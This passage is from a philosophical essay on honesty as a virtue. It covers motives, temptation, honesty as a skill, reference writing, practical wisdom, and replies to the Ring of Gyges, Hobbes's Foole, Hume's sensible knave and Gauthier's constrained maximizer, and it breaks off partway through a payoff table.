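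The argument's weak step is the inference that someone who fools other people will lose his own grip on the facts. Ben could say January, remember that it was December, and spend the bonus. New Ideal's *Tara Smith Defends Ayn Rand's Morality of Selfishness on Philosophy Podcast* reports that Smith answers such cases by stressing consistent principles applied with sensitivity to context, and that she thinks fraud like Bernie Madoff's is likely to lead to misery. Misery is a plausible result of Madoff's fraud, but a much less plausible result of giving one false date.

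Smith's view also conflates the reason for having a trait with the motive for a particular act, which Miller's definition distinguishes. A woman might decide to become honest because she thinks it will make her happy, and years later answer an auditor's question thinking only about when the bill came. Miller can count her as honest, but he would exclude someone who gave each true answer for her own happiness, even if she never lied.

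Julia Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), goes further and argues that good motives aren't necessary for virtue. On her view, a moral virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. She imagines creatures whose children live much longer if a parent beats them severely once, at a particular age. Only parents with a strong desire to beat children of that age can bring themselves to do it. Driver accepts that this ugly desire would be a virtue in such a world.

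By this standard, Esther and the man who tells the truth out of habit could both have a virtue. So could a boy in one of Um's examples, whose mother raised him so strictly that he is merely obsessed with not lying. Ben's trait is a readiness to say whatever benefits him. It probably does not do good systematically, because he tells the truth during audits and says false things elsewhere. But in a society that audited everyone all the time, his trait might do nearly as much good as Ada's honesty, and Driver's test would then give no strong reason to rank her trait above his.

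Someone who cares about the results of truth-telling may be happy to accept that, but it doesn't fit how people react to motives. A friend of Esther's who found out why she had always been truthful might well feel let down, without thinking that anything Esther had said was untrue. Driver could reply that people care about motives because motives usually predict behaviour. That explains a good deal, but not the friend's disappointment, since the friend has no reason to expect Esther to lie in future.

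### One honest motive or many?

Unlike the opponents discussed so far, other philosophers agree with Miller about excluding self-interest but disagree with him about which other motives can make truth-telling honest. Miller imagines someone who told the truth about past business failures, although a lie would have been much easier. Asked why, the person might say that the listener deserved to hear the truth, that he doesn't lie to his friends, that people need to be able to trust each other, that a good person wouldn't lie, or simply that it would not have been honest. Miller thinks any of these could be an honest person's reason. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse gives a similarly mixed list of reasons for honest acts, including "It was the truth" and "He asked me".

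Wilson (2018), in *Honesty as a Virtue*, instead proposes that a single motive is central to honesty, a deep motivation to avoid deception. Ben lacks this motivation because he only wants to avoid getting caught. The boy with the obsession may lack it too, since he minds lying but might be quite willing to mislead people with true statements. Um objects that a person can want to avoid deception for bad reasons, such as fear for her reputation, and that Wilson himself acknowledges that his account doesn't go deep enough to rule these out.

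Robert C. Roberts and Ryan West, in a 2020 chapter that Um quotes, agree that "not just any motivation to tell the truth will do". Oxford Pastorate's *The Virtue of Honesty* reports on a talk in which Roberts divided honesty into truthfulness and justice, or giving people what they deserve. He defined truthfulness as a "circumspect concern for truth in communication". It is "circumspect" because an honest person doesn't tell every truth to everybody, and cares about people and justice as well as truth. On this view, Ada might say December partly because she wants the accounts to be right and partly because the auditor is entitled to a straight answer. Carr, in *The Human and Educational Significance of Honesty*, also thinks honesty aims at truth. Um replies that a love of truth is better called intellectual honesty, and he thinks moral honesty should be concerned with the person one is talking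 to.

His own proposal is that an honest person acts out of respect for other people's right not to be deceived. Everyone has an interest in being in touch with reality, if only out of curiosity, and this gives them a claim against being deceived. The right can also be specific to a relationship and a subject. A wife has a right not to be deceived by her husband about whether he has had an affair, but a stranger may have no such right. The right not to be deceived is weaker than a right to know, because one can usually respect it by not saying anything misleading. But silence can violate it when the other person reasonably expects to be told. If a woman hides her cancer diagnosis from her wife for months, her wife will take her silence to mean that she is well.

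Um supports the proposal with a trivial example. Mola asks his friend Anya what the capital of Chile is. The answer will make no difference to his well-being, and she has nothing to gain from giving it. An honest person would still say Santiago. Her reason can't be concern for Mola's well-being, and Um thinks the best explanation is respect for his right not to be deceived. This respect needn't be on her mind at the time, as long as it is an underlying reason for her answer.

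He then argues that Miller's pluralism risks reducing honesty to other virtues. Suppose that, purely out of concern for Julie's safety, Jim tells her that a man plans to assault her. Telling her is good, but it shows kindness, because Jim would have lied if a lie had been better for her. If honest acts can come from kindness in one case and fairness in another, "honesty" might be just a name for some of the things that kind and fair people do.

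The objection is less damaging than it looks, because Miller's definition also excludes Jim. Someone who would lie whenever it was kinder doesn't have a sufficiently robust motive for telling the truth. Neither does a man whose only motive is friendship, since it gives him no reason to be truthful with an auditor he has never met. To meet the definition, a person's good motives must together cover nearly all the situations in which she might lie. A woman could meet it by telling the truth to her friends out of affection, to her customers out of fairness, and to everyone else because she thinks it her duty. Miller can call her honest, while Um would say that she is honest to some degree but doesn't fully possess the virtue.

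A pluralist can also deny that a virtue needs a motive of its own. People act bravely for their country, their children or their principles, but nobody concludes that courage is patriotism or parental love. Courage is distinguished by how people deal with danger, and honesty may likewise be distinguished by how they deal with the facts. This seems a good reply, though Um could say that honesty is more like kindness, which does have its own motive.

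They also disagree about acting for honesty's own sake. Um thinks that "because it's the honest thing to do" can't be the basic motive, because it presupposes that honesty matters without explaining why. Miller accepts it even from someone who can't give a further reason. Miller is probably right about the motive, since people can act for good reasons they can't explain, but Um is right that a theory of honesty has to explain those reasons. Both are more cautious about motives that concern one's own character. Miller thinks the desire to be an honest person can be admirable, unlike the desire to think of oneself as one. Um thinks even the desire to be honest is too self-regarding to be a fully honest person's main motive. Similarly, a kind person helps people because they need help, not in order to be kind.

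The motive we take to make truth-telling honest can affect which acts we count as dishonest. One example is lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Miller considers this lie dishonest but justified, because compassion outweighs honesty here. Um holds that the lie isn't dishonest, because the murderer has forfeited his right not to be deceived about where the victim is.

### The honest person who is tempted

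Ruth is a third bookkeeper with the same repair bill, and her auditor has no records. She badly wants the bonus. She types January, looks at it for a while, then deletes it and types December, because the auditor is relying on her. Only her own values keep her truthful. But by Miller's last clause she isn't fully honest, because she had a significant motive to distort the facts. As Byerly explains it, a strong motive of this kind would make her continent rather than virtuous.

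In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes a continent person, who has bad desires but acts well in spite of them, from a temperate person, who doesn't have them. He confines continence to bodily pleasures such as food and sex, and extends the word to money, honour and anger only by analogy. But he makes a similar point about virtue in general when he says that nobody would call a man just if he didn't enjoy acting justly. Hursthouse applies the idea to honesty with the case of two people who see someone drop a full purse. The first hurries to give it back without thinking of keeping it. The second is strongly tempted to keep it and has to conquer the temptation before giving it back. Hursthouse calls the second "less than thoroughly honest" and morally inferior to the first.

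Many people have the opposite reaction and think Ruth deserves more credit, because she gave up something she badly wanted, while Ada may have typed the date without a second thought. Kant similarly esteems the reluctant shopkeeper. Roberts thinks that honest people need self-control, courage and patience to resist short-term gain, which suggests that he, too, expects them to be tempted by it.

Philippa Foot's essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978) explains why both reactions can be right. Whether difficulty adds to a person's virtue or detracts from it depends on the source of the difficulty. If a man finds it hard not to steal because he is by character drawn to stealing, the difficulty shows that he is less than honest. Foot notes that people say of a thoroughly honest man that stealing "never entered his head". But if a man is poor and the money is lying there, his circumstances make the occasion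 more tempting, and acting honestly takes more virtue.

So it matters why Ruth wanted the bonus. Her struggle counts against her if she wanted it out of greed, but if she couldn't pay her rent, the need makes her honesty more impressive. The moment when she typed January is harder to judge. Foot's poor man seems to be in a tempting situation without being tempted, which may not be possible for somebody who really needs the money.

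Wanting money can be different from wanting to lie for it. Ada may need the bonus as much as Ruth does and strongly wish that the bill had come a few days later, but neither the need nor the wish is in itself a motive for saying that it did. John McDowell has argued that for a virtuous person, a requirement of virtue silences opposing considerations instead of outweighing them. Ada still knows what the bonus would pay for, but she doesn't treat it as a reason to give the wrong date. Ruth did, at least for a while. Miller's clause can allow for people who are briefly tempted, because it excludes only significant motives and he thinks that virtue comes in degrees.

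Foot's view also fits Carr's observation that people readily blame others for lying but don't praise truth-telling as they praise courage or generosity. Speakers lose nothing by making most true statements, so nothing in the circumstances makes them hard to make. But an auditor who learned that Ada was about to lose her flat would probably think better of her for having said December.

Ruth is a much better candidate than Ben to run the office abroad, because she told the truth when nobody could check. The manager might still prefer Ada, because Ruth weighs the truth against what she would gain from a lie, and the office abroad may handle much larger sums than a bookkeeper's bonus.

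## In what sense is honesty a skill?

Ada could mislead the auditor without meaning to, and avoiding that takes ability as well as good will. But an ability that helps her tell the truth may help her lie just as well. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates argues from this that the honest person and the liar are the same.

Hippias, a travelling teacher who says he has never met anyone better than himself at anything, has been lecturing on Homer. He thinks Homer made Achilles true and simple, and Odysseus wily and false. Socrates asks whether these are really two kinds of man. His argument runs roughly as follows:

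1. False people have the power to say false things when they wish. Someone without that power isn't false.
2. The person who knows a subject best has the most power to say false things about it. Hippias could give a wrong answer to three times seven hundred every time, but someone who couldn't multiply might try to lie and say 2,100 by accident.
3. The person who knows a subject best also has the most power to say true things about it.
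4. So the same person has the most power to speak both truly and falsely about arithmetic.
5. The same holds for geometry, astronomy and every other branch of knowledge.
6. So the true man and the false man are the same, and Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

The argument works up to and including step 5. Ada and Ben both know when the repair bill arrived, so either could give the right date or a convincing wrong one. A temporary clerk who had never seen the bill could do neither reliably. But step 6 doesn't follow. Under step 1, false people have the power to lie, but someone with that power need not be false. Socrates blurs this difference when he sums up step 1 as "the false are those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods".

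Socrates then asks whether it is better to do something badly on purpose or because one can't help it. Hippias agrees that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster, and he agrees about wrestlers, singers, archers and doctors too. Socrates next suggests that justice is a power, or knowledge, or both. If so, the better soul has more of it and does wrong only on purpose, so a man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates says he can't either. The words "if there be such a man" may allow Socrates to avoid this conclusion, since he argues in other dialogues that nobody does wrong willingly. Anyone who thinks Ben could give a false date on purpose has to find a different mistake in the argument.

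### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* finds two mistakes in the dialogue. One is to call a man false because he is able to deceive. The *Nicomachean Ethics* makes the same point about boasters, who are boasters because of their purpose, not their capacity. The other mistake concerns Socrates' example of limping. A man who limps on purpose is better off than one who can't help it, but only because he is mimicking a limp. If he made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse off.

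This explains why the arithmetic example misleads. When Hippias gives a wrong product on purpose, he is mimicking someone who is bad at arithmetic but is still good at it himself. If Ben gave a false date on purpose, he would actually be lying, not mimicking a liar.

Aristotle gives a general test for telling arts from virtues in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In an art, the person who "errs willingly is preferable", but in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. A bookkeeper who deliberately adds up a column wrongly is probably better at sums than one who does it by accident, but she is less honest.

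In book II, Aristotle explains why virtues differ from arts. The goodness of an art's product lies in the product itself, so it only has to turn out well. For an act to be just or temperate, the person must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Of these conditions, only knowledge matters much in the arts. Ben's 100 true answers are like the products of an art, because the auditor can use them whatever Ben was thinking. But Ben met only the condition of knowledge, so giving them was not an honest act in Aristotle's sense.

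### Learning to be honest

Aristotle often compares virtues with skills, and some modern philosophers think virtues are a kind of skill. The best-known is Julia Annas, who takes her account of skill from Socrates. As Matt Stichter explains in *Ethical Expertise* (2006), she holds that experts can teach a genuine skill, unlike a knack that people pick up by watching. They also understand the principles that unify the whole field, and can use them to explain and justify what they do. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Annas adds a "drive to aspire", meaning that learners try to understand what they are doing and do it better, instead of copying their teacher.

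Suppose Ada tells a trainee never to change the date on a bill. He can follow the rule by rote and get the repair bill right. But if he understands the reason for the rule, he can see that "I entered it on 4 January" might do as much harm as a false date, although it breaks no rule about dates. Annas's demand for a unified grasp also explains why people hesitate to call someone honest who tells her friends the truth and lies to her parents. On this account she hasn't mastered even part of honesty, because if she understood why she shouldn't deceive her friends, she would see that much the same reasons apply to her parents.

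Stichter objects that Annas sets the standard too high. Plenty of plumbers learned their trade by watching someone else and couldn't state its principles. Annas grants that many skills don't meet her third condition, and Stichter complains that her only example of one that does is medicine. Even that example was controversial in the ancient world. *On Ancient Medicine* held that doctors had made progress by trial and error, without deep theories. John McDowell likewise thinks a kind person may see what she does simply as "the thing to do". This seems right about honesty too. If Ada could say only "It came in December", nobody would think her less honest. Being able to explain herself would help her teach the trainee, and perhaps notice her own mistakes, but it doesn't seem necessary for honesty.

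Stichter's version of the skill model, in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2015), relies on psychological research into expertise. By common estimates, becoming an expert takes ten years or 10,000 hours. People who only repeat a task reach an acceptable level and then stop improving. To keep improving, they need deliberate practice, which means choosing a specific weakness, attempting what they can't yet do, getting feedback, and adjusting. Experts also have to keep practising to stay at the same level, much as Westacott claims that character withers without exercise. Stichter's *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* adds that experience lets people such as fire commanders recognise a situation and act without deliberating, but that they have to slow down when the situation is new.

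Feedback is harder to get in honesty than in tennis. A tennis player sees the ball land out, but a person who has misled a colleague often never learns of it, because the colleague hasn't noticed either. So decades of conversation may not make someone better at giving people a true picture. She would have to seek feedback, for example by asking a client to explain what he has understood in his own words. Stichter stresses that learners must monitor themselves because a coach won't always be there, and this seems especially important for honesty.

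### Can a skill be a virtue?

One objection to calling honesty a skill is that people can misuse skills. Stichter describes a psychopath who is as good as any generous person at anticipating what people need, and uses the ability to exploit them. Mary, who told John that Valentino had been ill and kept quiet about their date, also needed a good sense of what John would conclude. Aristotle pointed out that people keep a skill even when they deliberately misuse it, so a chess master who loses on purpose for a bet is still a chess master. Kindness is different, because someone who is cruel on purpose is not kind.

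A related worry is that skills aim at products, which we can judge without asking why anyone made them. A surgeon who operates only for the money may heal her patients as well as one who cares about them. Skills also don't seem to require a firm character. The philosopher Gary Watson observes that indifference on the tennis court doesn't count against a player's skill, but a half-hearted attempt to save someone's life counts against a person's character. An expert who can't be bothered to play well today can still prove her skill tomorrow, but telling the truth tomorrow won't show that someone who lied today to save trouble was fully honest all along.

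Robert C. Roberts responds that virtues such as patience resemble skills even here. On his view, a man who deliberately loses his temper may have acted badly, but he hasn't shown that he lacks patience, only that he chose not to use it. Stichter rejects this, because choosing not to be patient when morality requires it looks like a failure to be patient. Likewise, Ben wouldn't be an honest man who had chosen not to use his honesty.

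Stichter instead argues that expertise involves commitment, as virtue does. Nobody gets through years of deliberate practice without wanting to do well. We can also judge the performer as well as the performance. Watson himself holds that a good tennis player is committed to the game as well as good at it. In the same way, a surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations to make money is a bad doctor, even if she performs them well.

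The point about practice is fairly weak. Wanting to become good at something is different from wanting to use it well, and a confidence trickster may have practised for years. The point about performers is better, but a person can be fully committed to a bad practice. Stichter accepts this and gives the example of an expert in deceptive advertising. He thinks the example reveals the one real difference between virtues and other skills. The aim of chess is to win, and a chess player can be an expert without asking whether winning matters, but an honest person needs practical wisdom about what is worth doing. A tennis player who misses her match to help the victims of a car accident shows practical wisdom, but that doesn't make her a better tennis player. Stichter concludes that virtues are specifically moral skills, which require practical wisdom because they deal with morality. Every virtue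 could therefore still be a skill, despite this difference.

An Aristotelian could reply that this concedes most of Aristotle's point, since Ada differs from a gifted deceiver in what she cares about. That seems true, but it is no reason to stop comparing honesty to a skill. Honesty can be a moral skill, meaning a learned ability to act well in varied situations combined with a commitment to using that ability well. Socrates' argument doesn't apply to a moral skill, because someone willing to deceive people with the ability lacks the commitment.

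### What an honest person is good at

Stichter borrows an example from Rosalind Hursthouse that shows what ability adds to good intentions. Two people want equally to save a child who is drowning in a fast river, but only one knows how. The first jumps straight in and can't catch up. The second runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, and then jumps in.

Honesty seems to require at least four such abilities. One is noticing when a true statement will mislead, which depends on what the listener already believes. "I entered it on 4 January" wouldn't mislead a colleague who is holding the December bill, but it would mislead an auditor who has just asked when the bill arrived.

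Honesty also takes skill in judging what the listener is owed. Ada should tell the auditor about a disputed bill even if the auditor forgot to ask, but she needn't mention her own divorce. Sungwoo Um's account of the right not to be deceived gives some guidance, but it still takes judgement to know what a particular person reasonably expects to be told.

Honesty also requires the skill of saying something unwelcome without distorting it. A surgeon who says there were "some complications" when the operation failed has softened the news so much that it is no longer true. A surgeon who is brutal about the failure may frighten the patient into thinking that nothing more can be done.

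An honest person also has to catch her own self-deception, which Miller, in the Blog of the APA interview, lists among the things honesty rules out. Ada has to estimate whether a slow customer will pay. A hopeful estimate would help her bonus, and she can easily find reasons to be hopeful. By the time the auditor asks, Ada believes the figure, so there is no lie to detect. But she can check her old estimates, and if they were too hopeful five years running, she has good reason to distrust this one.

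A swindler could use most of these abilities. He needs to know what people will infer from his words, and it helps if he doesn't fool himself. But he doesn't need to judge what his listener is owed, though he may need to know what she thinks she is owed. This fits Stichter's view that virtue, unlike most skills, requires judgements about what matters.

### A reference for a weak candidate

Suppose Leo, a junior bookkeeper, has worked under Ada for two years. He is punctual and popular, and his daily entries are accurate. But Ada has quietly redone every one of his month-end reconciliations, which check the firm's books against the bank's figures. He has now applied to run payroll on his own for a charity with 200 staff, and he asks Ada for a reference. She likes him, and he badly needs the job.

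The firm has a rule that every statement in a reference must be true and must have support in the employee's file. A personnel officer checks each sentence. Ada could write:

> Leo is punctual and well liked, and his daily entries are accurate. In two years I have never had a complaint about him.

Every word of the letter is true, and the officer would approve it. But the charity asked whether Leo could run a payroll, and it will probably take the letter to mean that he can.

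The firm could tighten the rule by requiring references to mention every weakness, but then Ada would have to report that Leo was often late with his work in the spring when his father was dying, which is private and has little bearing on how he would do the job. Requiring her to mention every *relevant* weakness would be better, but someone has to decide what is relevant. The officer can't, because the file contains only finished reconciliations and doesn't show who finished them. The firm could instead limit references to dates and job titles. This form of prevention would work, but the charity would learn almost nothing.

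A form with direct questions would do more. If the charity asks "Has he done a reconciliation without help?", Ada has to tell the truth, lie, or leave a suspicious blank. The charity could also ask whether she would give Leo sole charge of a payroll, but her answer would be an opinion, and nobody could prove she didn't hold it. If Ben were Leo's manager and wanted to get rid of him, he could say yes without believing it. The charity might complain a year later, but by then Ben could blame the training Leo got there.

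The rule runs out because the officer can compare sentences with a file, whereas whether the letter misleads depends on what its reader will make of it. Ada has to think about that reader. If managers in her trade usually exaggerate, a plain "Leo is competent" may sound like a warning, and a frank list of his faults may make him seem hopeless. She might also notice herself thinking that he would grow into the job. A good test is whether she would put him in sole charge of her own firm's payroll, and she finds that she wouldn't. So she writes:

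> Leo keeps accurate daily records and people enjoy working with him. He has not yet done a month-end reconciliation without help. I would not put him in sole charge of a payroll now, but I think he could learn to run one with someone checking his work.

Before she sends it, she tells Leo what it says, so that he can ask someone else if he prefers.

Another honest person might decline to write at all, though the charity may draw its own conclusions from a refusal. A new manager just as well-meaning as Ada might write the first letter without seeing what was wrong with it. On Miller's definition he hasn't been dishonest, because he didn't intentionally distort the facts. This suggests that the skill is needed more to give people what they want from an honest person than to avoid dishonesty. But if he kept sending letters like that and never wondered how people read them, one might begin to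 doubt how much he cared about the truth.

### Is practical wisdom one thing?

Ada had to see how the charity would read the letter, find the right words, and weigh Leo's need for a job against the charity's need to pay its staff correctly. Followers of Aristotle would say that all of this took practical wisdom. On what Miller calls the standard model, practical wisdom is a character trait psychologically distinct from honesty and the other moral virtues, but necessary for them to count as virtues. Miller's *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021) uses honesty as a case study to question whether such a trait exists.

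De Caro, Navarini and Vaccarezza (2024), in *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot be Eliminated*, set out Miller's three concerns before trying to answer them. The first is that practical wisdom may make the virtues redundant. If Ada already relies on it to know what to aim at, what matters in this case and how to say it, her honesty may have no role left. The second is that the list of its functions looks arbitrary. Miller found seven in the literature, including setting ends, choosing means, handling conflicts and perceiving what matters. By 2023 he had added two more, finding the mean and regulating emotions, which itself lends his concern some support. The third is that the functions are so varied that it is unclear why a single trait should perform them all. For example, seeing how a stranger will read a phrase has little obvious connection with staying calm when Leo is upset.

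Miller takes seriously the conclusion that "practical wisdom does not exist", except as a convenient label for a set of separate capacities. He doubts that there is a further trait behind these capacities, not that honest people need them.

Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers reply by comparing practical wisdom to a decathlon, which consists of ten events but can't be fully described by discussing them one at a time. The analogy helps with the third concern, since one thing can have varied parts. But it doesn't show that practical wisdom is a single trait in anyone's mind, because a decathlete's running and throwing could be separate abilities that she happens to combine.

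De Caro and colleagues prefer to compare practical wisdom with the expertise of a wine critic, who uses the same judgement to compare two bottles and to suggest how to improve a vintage. They think practical wisdom is the one core virtue, and that honesty and kindness are forms it takes in different parts of life. They therefore accept Miller's first concern, that practical wisdom absorbs the other virtues, but don't see it as a problem. Kristjánsson objects that children develop separate virtues long before they have practical wisdom. This is a serious difficulty, since a six-year-old who admits to breaking a window seems to show at least the beginnings of honesty.

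Stichter's position lies between these. He denies that practical wisdom is a single skill, because a broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people doesn't fit the model of a skill. But he thinks it has a unifying role, because people have to reach one decision that takes everything into account. Ada's case supports him on this point, since she could send only one letter however many capacities she used.

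Miller's concern about unity also applies to the skill of honesty, because the four abilities may not go together. Someone could be excellent at breaking bad news to clients but poor at noticing when her own forecasts are wishful. The manager choosing someone for the office abroad could learn a good deal about Ada's tact and regard for the truth from her letter about Leo, but he would have to look at her old estimates to find out whether she fools herself about money.

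## Is there reason to be honest when nobody can find out?

Ada could have sent the charity the flattering letter about Leo, and nobody could have proved that she meant to mislead. She wrote the more honest one because she cares about giving people a true picture. Philosophers have long asked whether someone who doesn't already care about that has any reason to be honest when they wouldn't be caught lying.

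The best-known version of the problem concerns justice, which for Plato includes honest dealing. In Book II of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Plato's brother Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good in itself and not only for its rewards. He says most people think of justice as they do of medical treatment, which nobody wants for its own sake. He also describes a theory of how justice began, which holds that the best thing is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong and be unable to take revenge. People who couldn't be sure of the best compromised by agreeing neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Glaucon doesn't believe this theory, but he has never heard a reply that satisfied him.

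### The ring and the two lives

Glaucon tells a story to show that people keep to the compromise unwillingly (359c–360d). A shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. At a meeting of the shepherds he happens to turn the setting towards his palm, and the others start talking about him as if he had left. He experiments and finds that turning the setting inwards always makes him invisible. He then arranges to go to the palace as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

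Glaucon claims that a just man with a ring that made him invisible would behave no differently from an unjust one. He offers this as evidence that "no one is just of his own will but only from constraint". He adds that if someone had the ring and still refused to do wrong, people would praise him in front of one another but privately think him a fool.

Glaucon then compares two lives and asks which man is happier (360e–362c). A perfectly unjust man is so good at injustice that everybody thinks he is just, and if he slips, he can talk or force his way out of trouble. A perfectly just man has a reputation for the worst injustice and keeps it until he dies. The unjust man wins office, marries into whatever family he likes and grows rich, while the just man is tortured on the rack and finally crucified.

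Comparing the two lives is a cleaner test than the ring. The ring removes the risk of detection but leaves the rewards of a good name, so an owner who behaves well may still be after those rewards. Glaucon himself says that as long as people honour the just man, nobody can be sure whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the honours. The ring also gives its owner new powers, since he can walk into any house and kill anyone he likes. If he goes wrong, it may be because he has never faced such temptations before, rather than because only fear had kept him honest.

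The story of the ring is also a prediction about what people would do, which experiments can test on a small scale. Even if the prediction is correct, people might still have good reason to be honest. Most people may eat too much at a free buffet, but that doesn't show that overeating is good for them. Glaucon asks directly whether justice is worth having when he compares the two lives.

An audit could produce a mild version of each case. If the auditor has no records, Ben can lie without being caught, as he could with the ring. For the two lives, suppose instead that her records wrongly date the repair bill to January. Ada truthfully says December and loses her bonus, and the auditor becomes convinced that she has been moving costs from one year to another. Ben falsely says January and keeps his bonus, and the auditor praises his accuracy. Anyone who would still rather be Ada must think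 that honesty has value apart from its rewards.

### Plato's answer

Plato's answer, which Socrates develops over the following books, is that injustice damages the unjust person's own soul. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. In a just person, reason rules, spirit supports it, and appetite doesn't take over. Socrates compares this order to health, so asking whether undetected injustice benefits a person is like asking whether undetected illness does. In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato's worst case is a tyrant who can take whatever he wants but is "truly poor", because he has more desires than anyone, can't satisfy them, and lives in constant fear. An introduction to *The Ring of Gyges*, a teaching edition of Glaucon's story, points out that Glaucon seems unaware of how actions shape the soul of the person who acts.

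This is the right kind of answer, because it would apply even to a man nobody could ever catch. But it is more convincing about tyrants than about Ben. Socrates says that a man with a well-ordered soul would be the last person to embezzle money left in his care, but he doesn't really show why. A cool-headed man with modest appetites might still work out that one false date is safe. Plato would deny that reason rules such a man, because he thinks reason not only calculates but also loves truth and knows what is good. Someone who doesn't already share this view of reason has little cause to accept the conclusion.

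The torture makes the answer even harder to accept. Aristotle thought it was nonsense to call a good man happy while he is on the rack. Socrates can agree, because he only has to show that the just man is better off than the unjust one, but even that is a strong claim to make about a man being tortured.

### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes argued with a similar opponent on the opponent's own terms. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of his *Leviathan* (1651), a "Foole" says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice". He accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and call it unjust to break them. But he doesn't see why breaking one would be unreasonable when he would gain by it, especially if the gain would put him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power. One of his examples is winning a kingdom by unjust violence.

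Hobbes considers only promises where the other party has already done his part, or where some power can enforce the agreement. He argues that an act that you can expect to destroy you isn't reasonable, even if it turns out well by luck. Nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can't expect any society to accept him. If one does, it is "by the errors of other men, which he could not foresee", and he can't sensibly stake his life on those.

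But a sensible Foole wouldn't declare anything. Hobbes admits that the Foole mostly speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue". Other people's errors can also be easy to foresee. If Ben knows that the auditor has lost her records, he can count on her to miss a false date. Hobbes gives a good reason not to risk everything on a conspiracy to seize the throne, but hardly any reason not to tell a small, safe lie.

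The Foole is awkward for Hobbes because both men reason from self-interest. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* calls the line between their views "very fine indeed". But Hobbes doesn't think self-interest is enough to make a man just. Later in the chapter he separates just men from men who are merely "guiltless". An unjust man who avoids wrongdoing out of fear keeps his unjust character, because his will is framed "by the apparent benefit of what he is to do". A just man scorns to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise, an attitude Hobbes thinks is rare. By this standard Ben was guiltless during the audit. If the Foole accepted Hobbes's argument and kept all his covenants, he would be guiltless too, but still wouldn't be just.

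### Hume's sensible knave

A hundred years later David Hume, in the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a more careful opponent, the "sensible knave". The knave agrees that society depends on respect for property and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he notices that a particular dishonest act can make him much richer without doing society much harm. So he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", and he might well tell the truth more than 99 per cent of the time.

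Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will convince him. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost an important motive to virtue, and his behaviour will probably match his opinions. Hume still gives three reasons to be honest. Peace of mind and a satisfactory review of one's own conduct are necessary for happiness. Knaves also tend to get caught, because they plan to cheat moderately and in secret but go too far when a tempting opportunity comes along. Even a knave who never gets caught has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

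Only the argument about getting caught would do much to persuade the knave himself. It is plausible, since people who lie whenever it seems safe will sometimes misjudge, and one mistake could do them more harm than all their earlier lies did them good. But it doesn't apply to a lie that really is safe. Peace of mind doesn't give the knave a reason to be honest either, because a knave who doesn't mind lying won't lose it by lying. Ada would lose hers if she lied, but only because she already minds lying.

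Hume seems to be reassuring people who are already honest that they aren't fools, and may not have been trying to convert the knave. His answer is rather good as reassurance. Someone tempted by the knave's reasoning can remember that she would dislike being a knave and that she doesn't need the money very much.

### Gauthier's argument

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole and the knave an answer they would have to accept. In a 1967 paper he had said that nobody could. He thought it paradoxical that appealing to advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he wrote of this view, "I was wrong". He developed his answer fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

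Suppose that two bookkeepers at different firms agree to swap lists of customers who pay late. Each wants a true list from the other, but each would gain by sending a false one and keeping the best customers. If a customer on neither list fails to pay, he may simply have had a bad year, so nobody can prove that a list was false. The payoffs to you, which come from a game in Gauthier's lecture, are:

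| | The other list is true | The other list is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Your list is true** | $2 | −$3 |
| **Your list is false** | $3 | $1 |

Whatever the other bookkeeper does, you do better by sending a false list. But if you both reason this way, you each get $1 when you could have had $2. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, includes truth-telling among the everyday practices that can have this structure.

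Gauthier asked what kind of person it is most beneficial to be, rather than which list to send. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will benefit him most, so he sends a false list. A constrained maximizer sends a true one if she expects the other person to do the same, even though a false one would benefit her more.

Suppose everybody can see what everybody else is like. Nobody sends a straightforward maximizer a true list, so he always gets $1. A constrained maximizer gets $2 when she meets another constrained maximizer and $1 otherwise. If the chance of meeting one is p, she expects 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p dollars. This is more than $1 as long as there are others like her. Each time she swaps true lists, she gives up the extra dollar she could have had by lying, but she gets into swaps that a known liar can't.

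Real people aren't transparent, so Gauthier assumed instead that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Whether it pays to be constrained then depends on how good those judgements are. Let r be the share of people who are constrained and a the chance of a correct reading. Gauthier used separate figures for the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and the chance that one of them is taken in by a cheat. To keep the example simple, suppose that the first is a and the second is 1 − a. Anyone who doesn't expect a true list sends a false one. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

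> constrained = 1 + ra − 4(1 − r)(1 − a)
>
> straightforward = 1 + 2r(1 − a)

Everyone starts from the $1 that people get by sending each other false lists. A constrained person gains $1 whenever she and another constrained person recognise each other, and loses $4 whenever a cheat takes her in. A straightforward person gains $2 whenever he takes in someone constrained. Being constrained therefore pays if:

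> a / (1 − a) > 4/r − 2

If four people in five are constrained, the right-hand side is 3, so a has to be above 0.75:

| Chance of a correct reading | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
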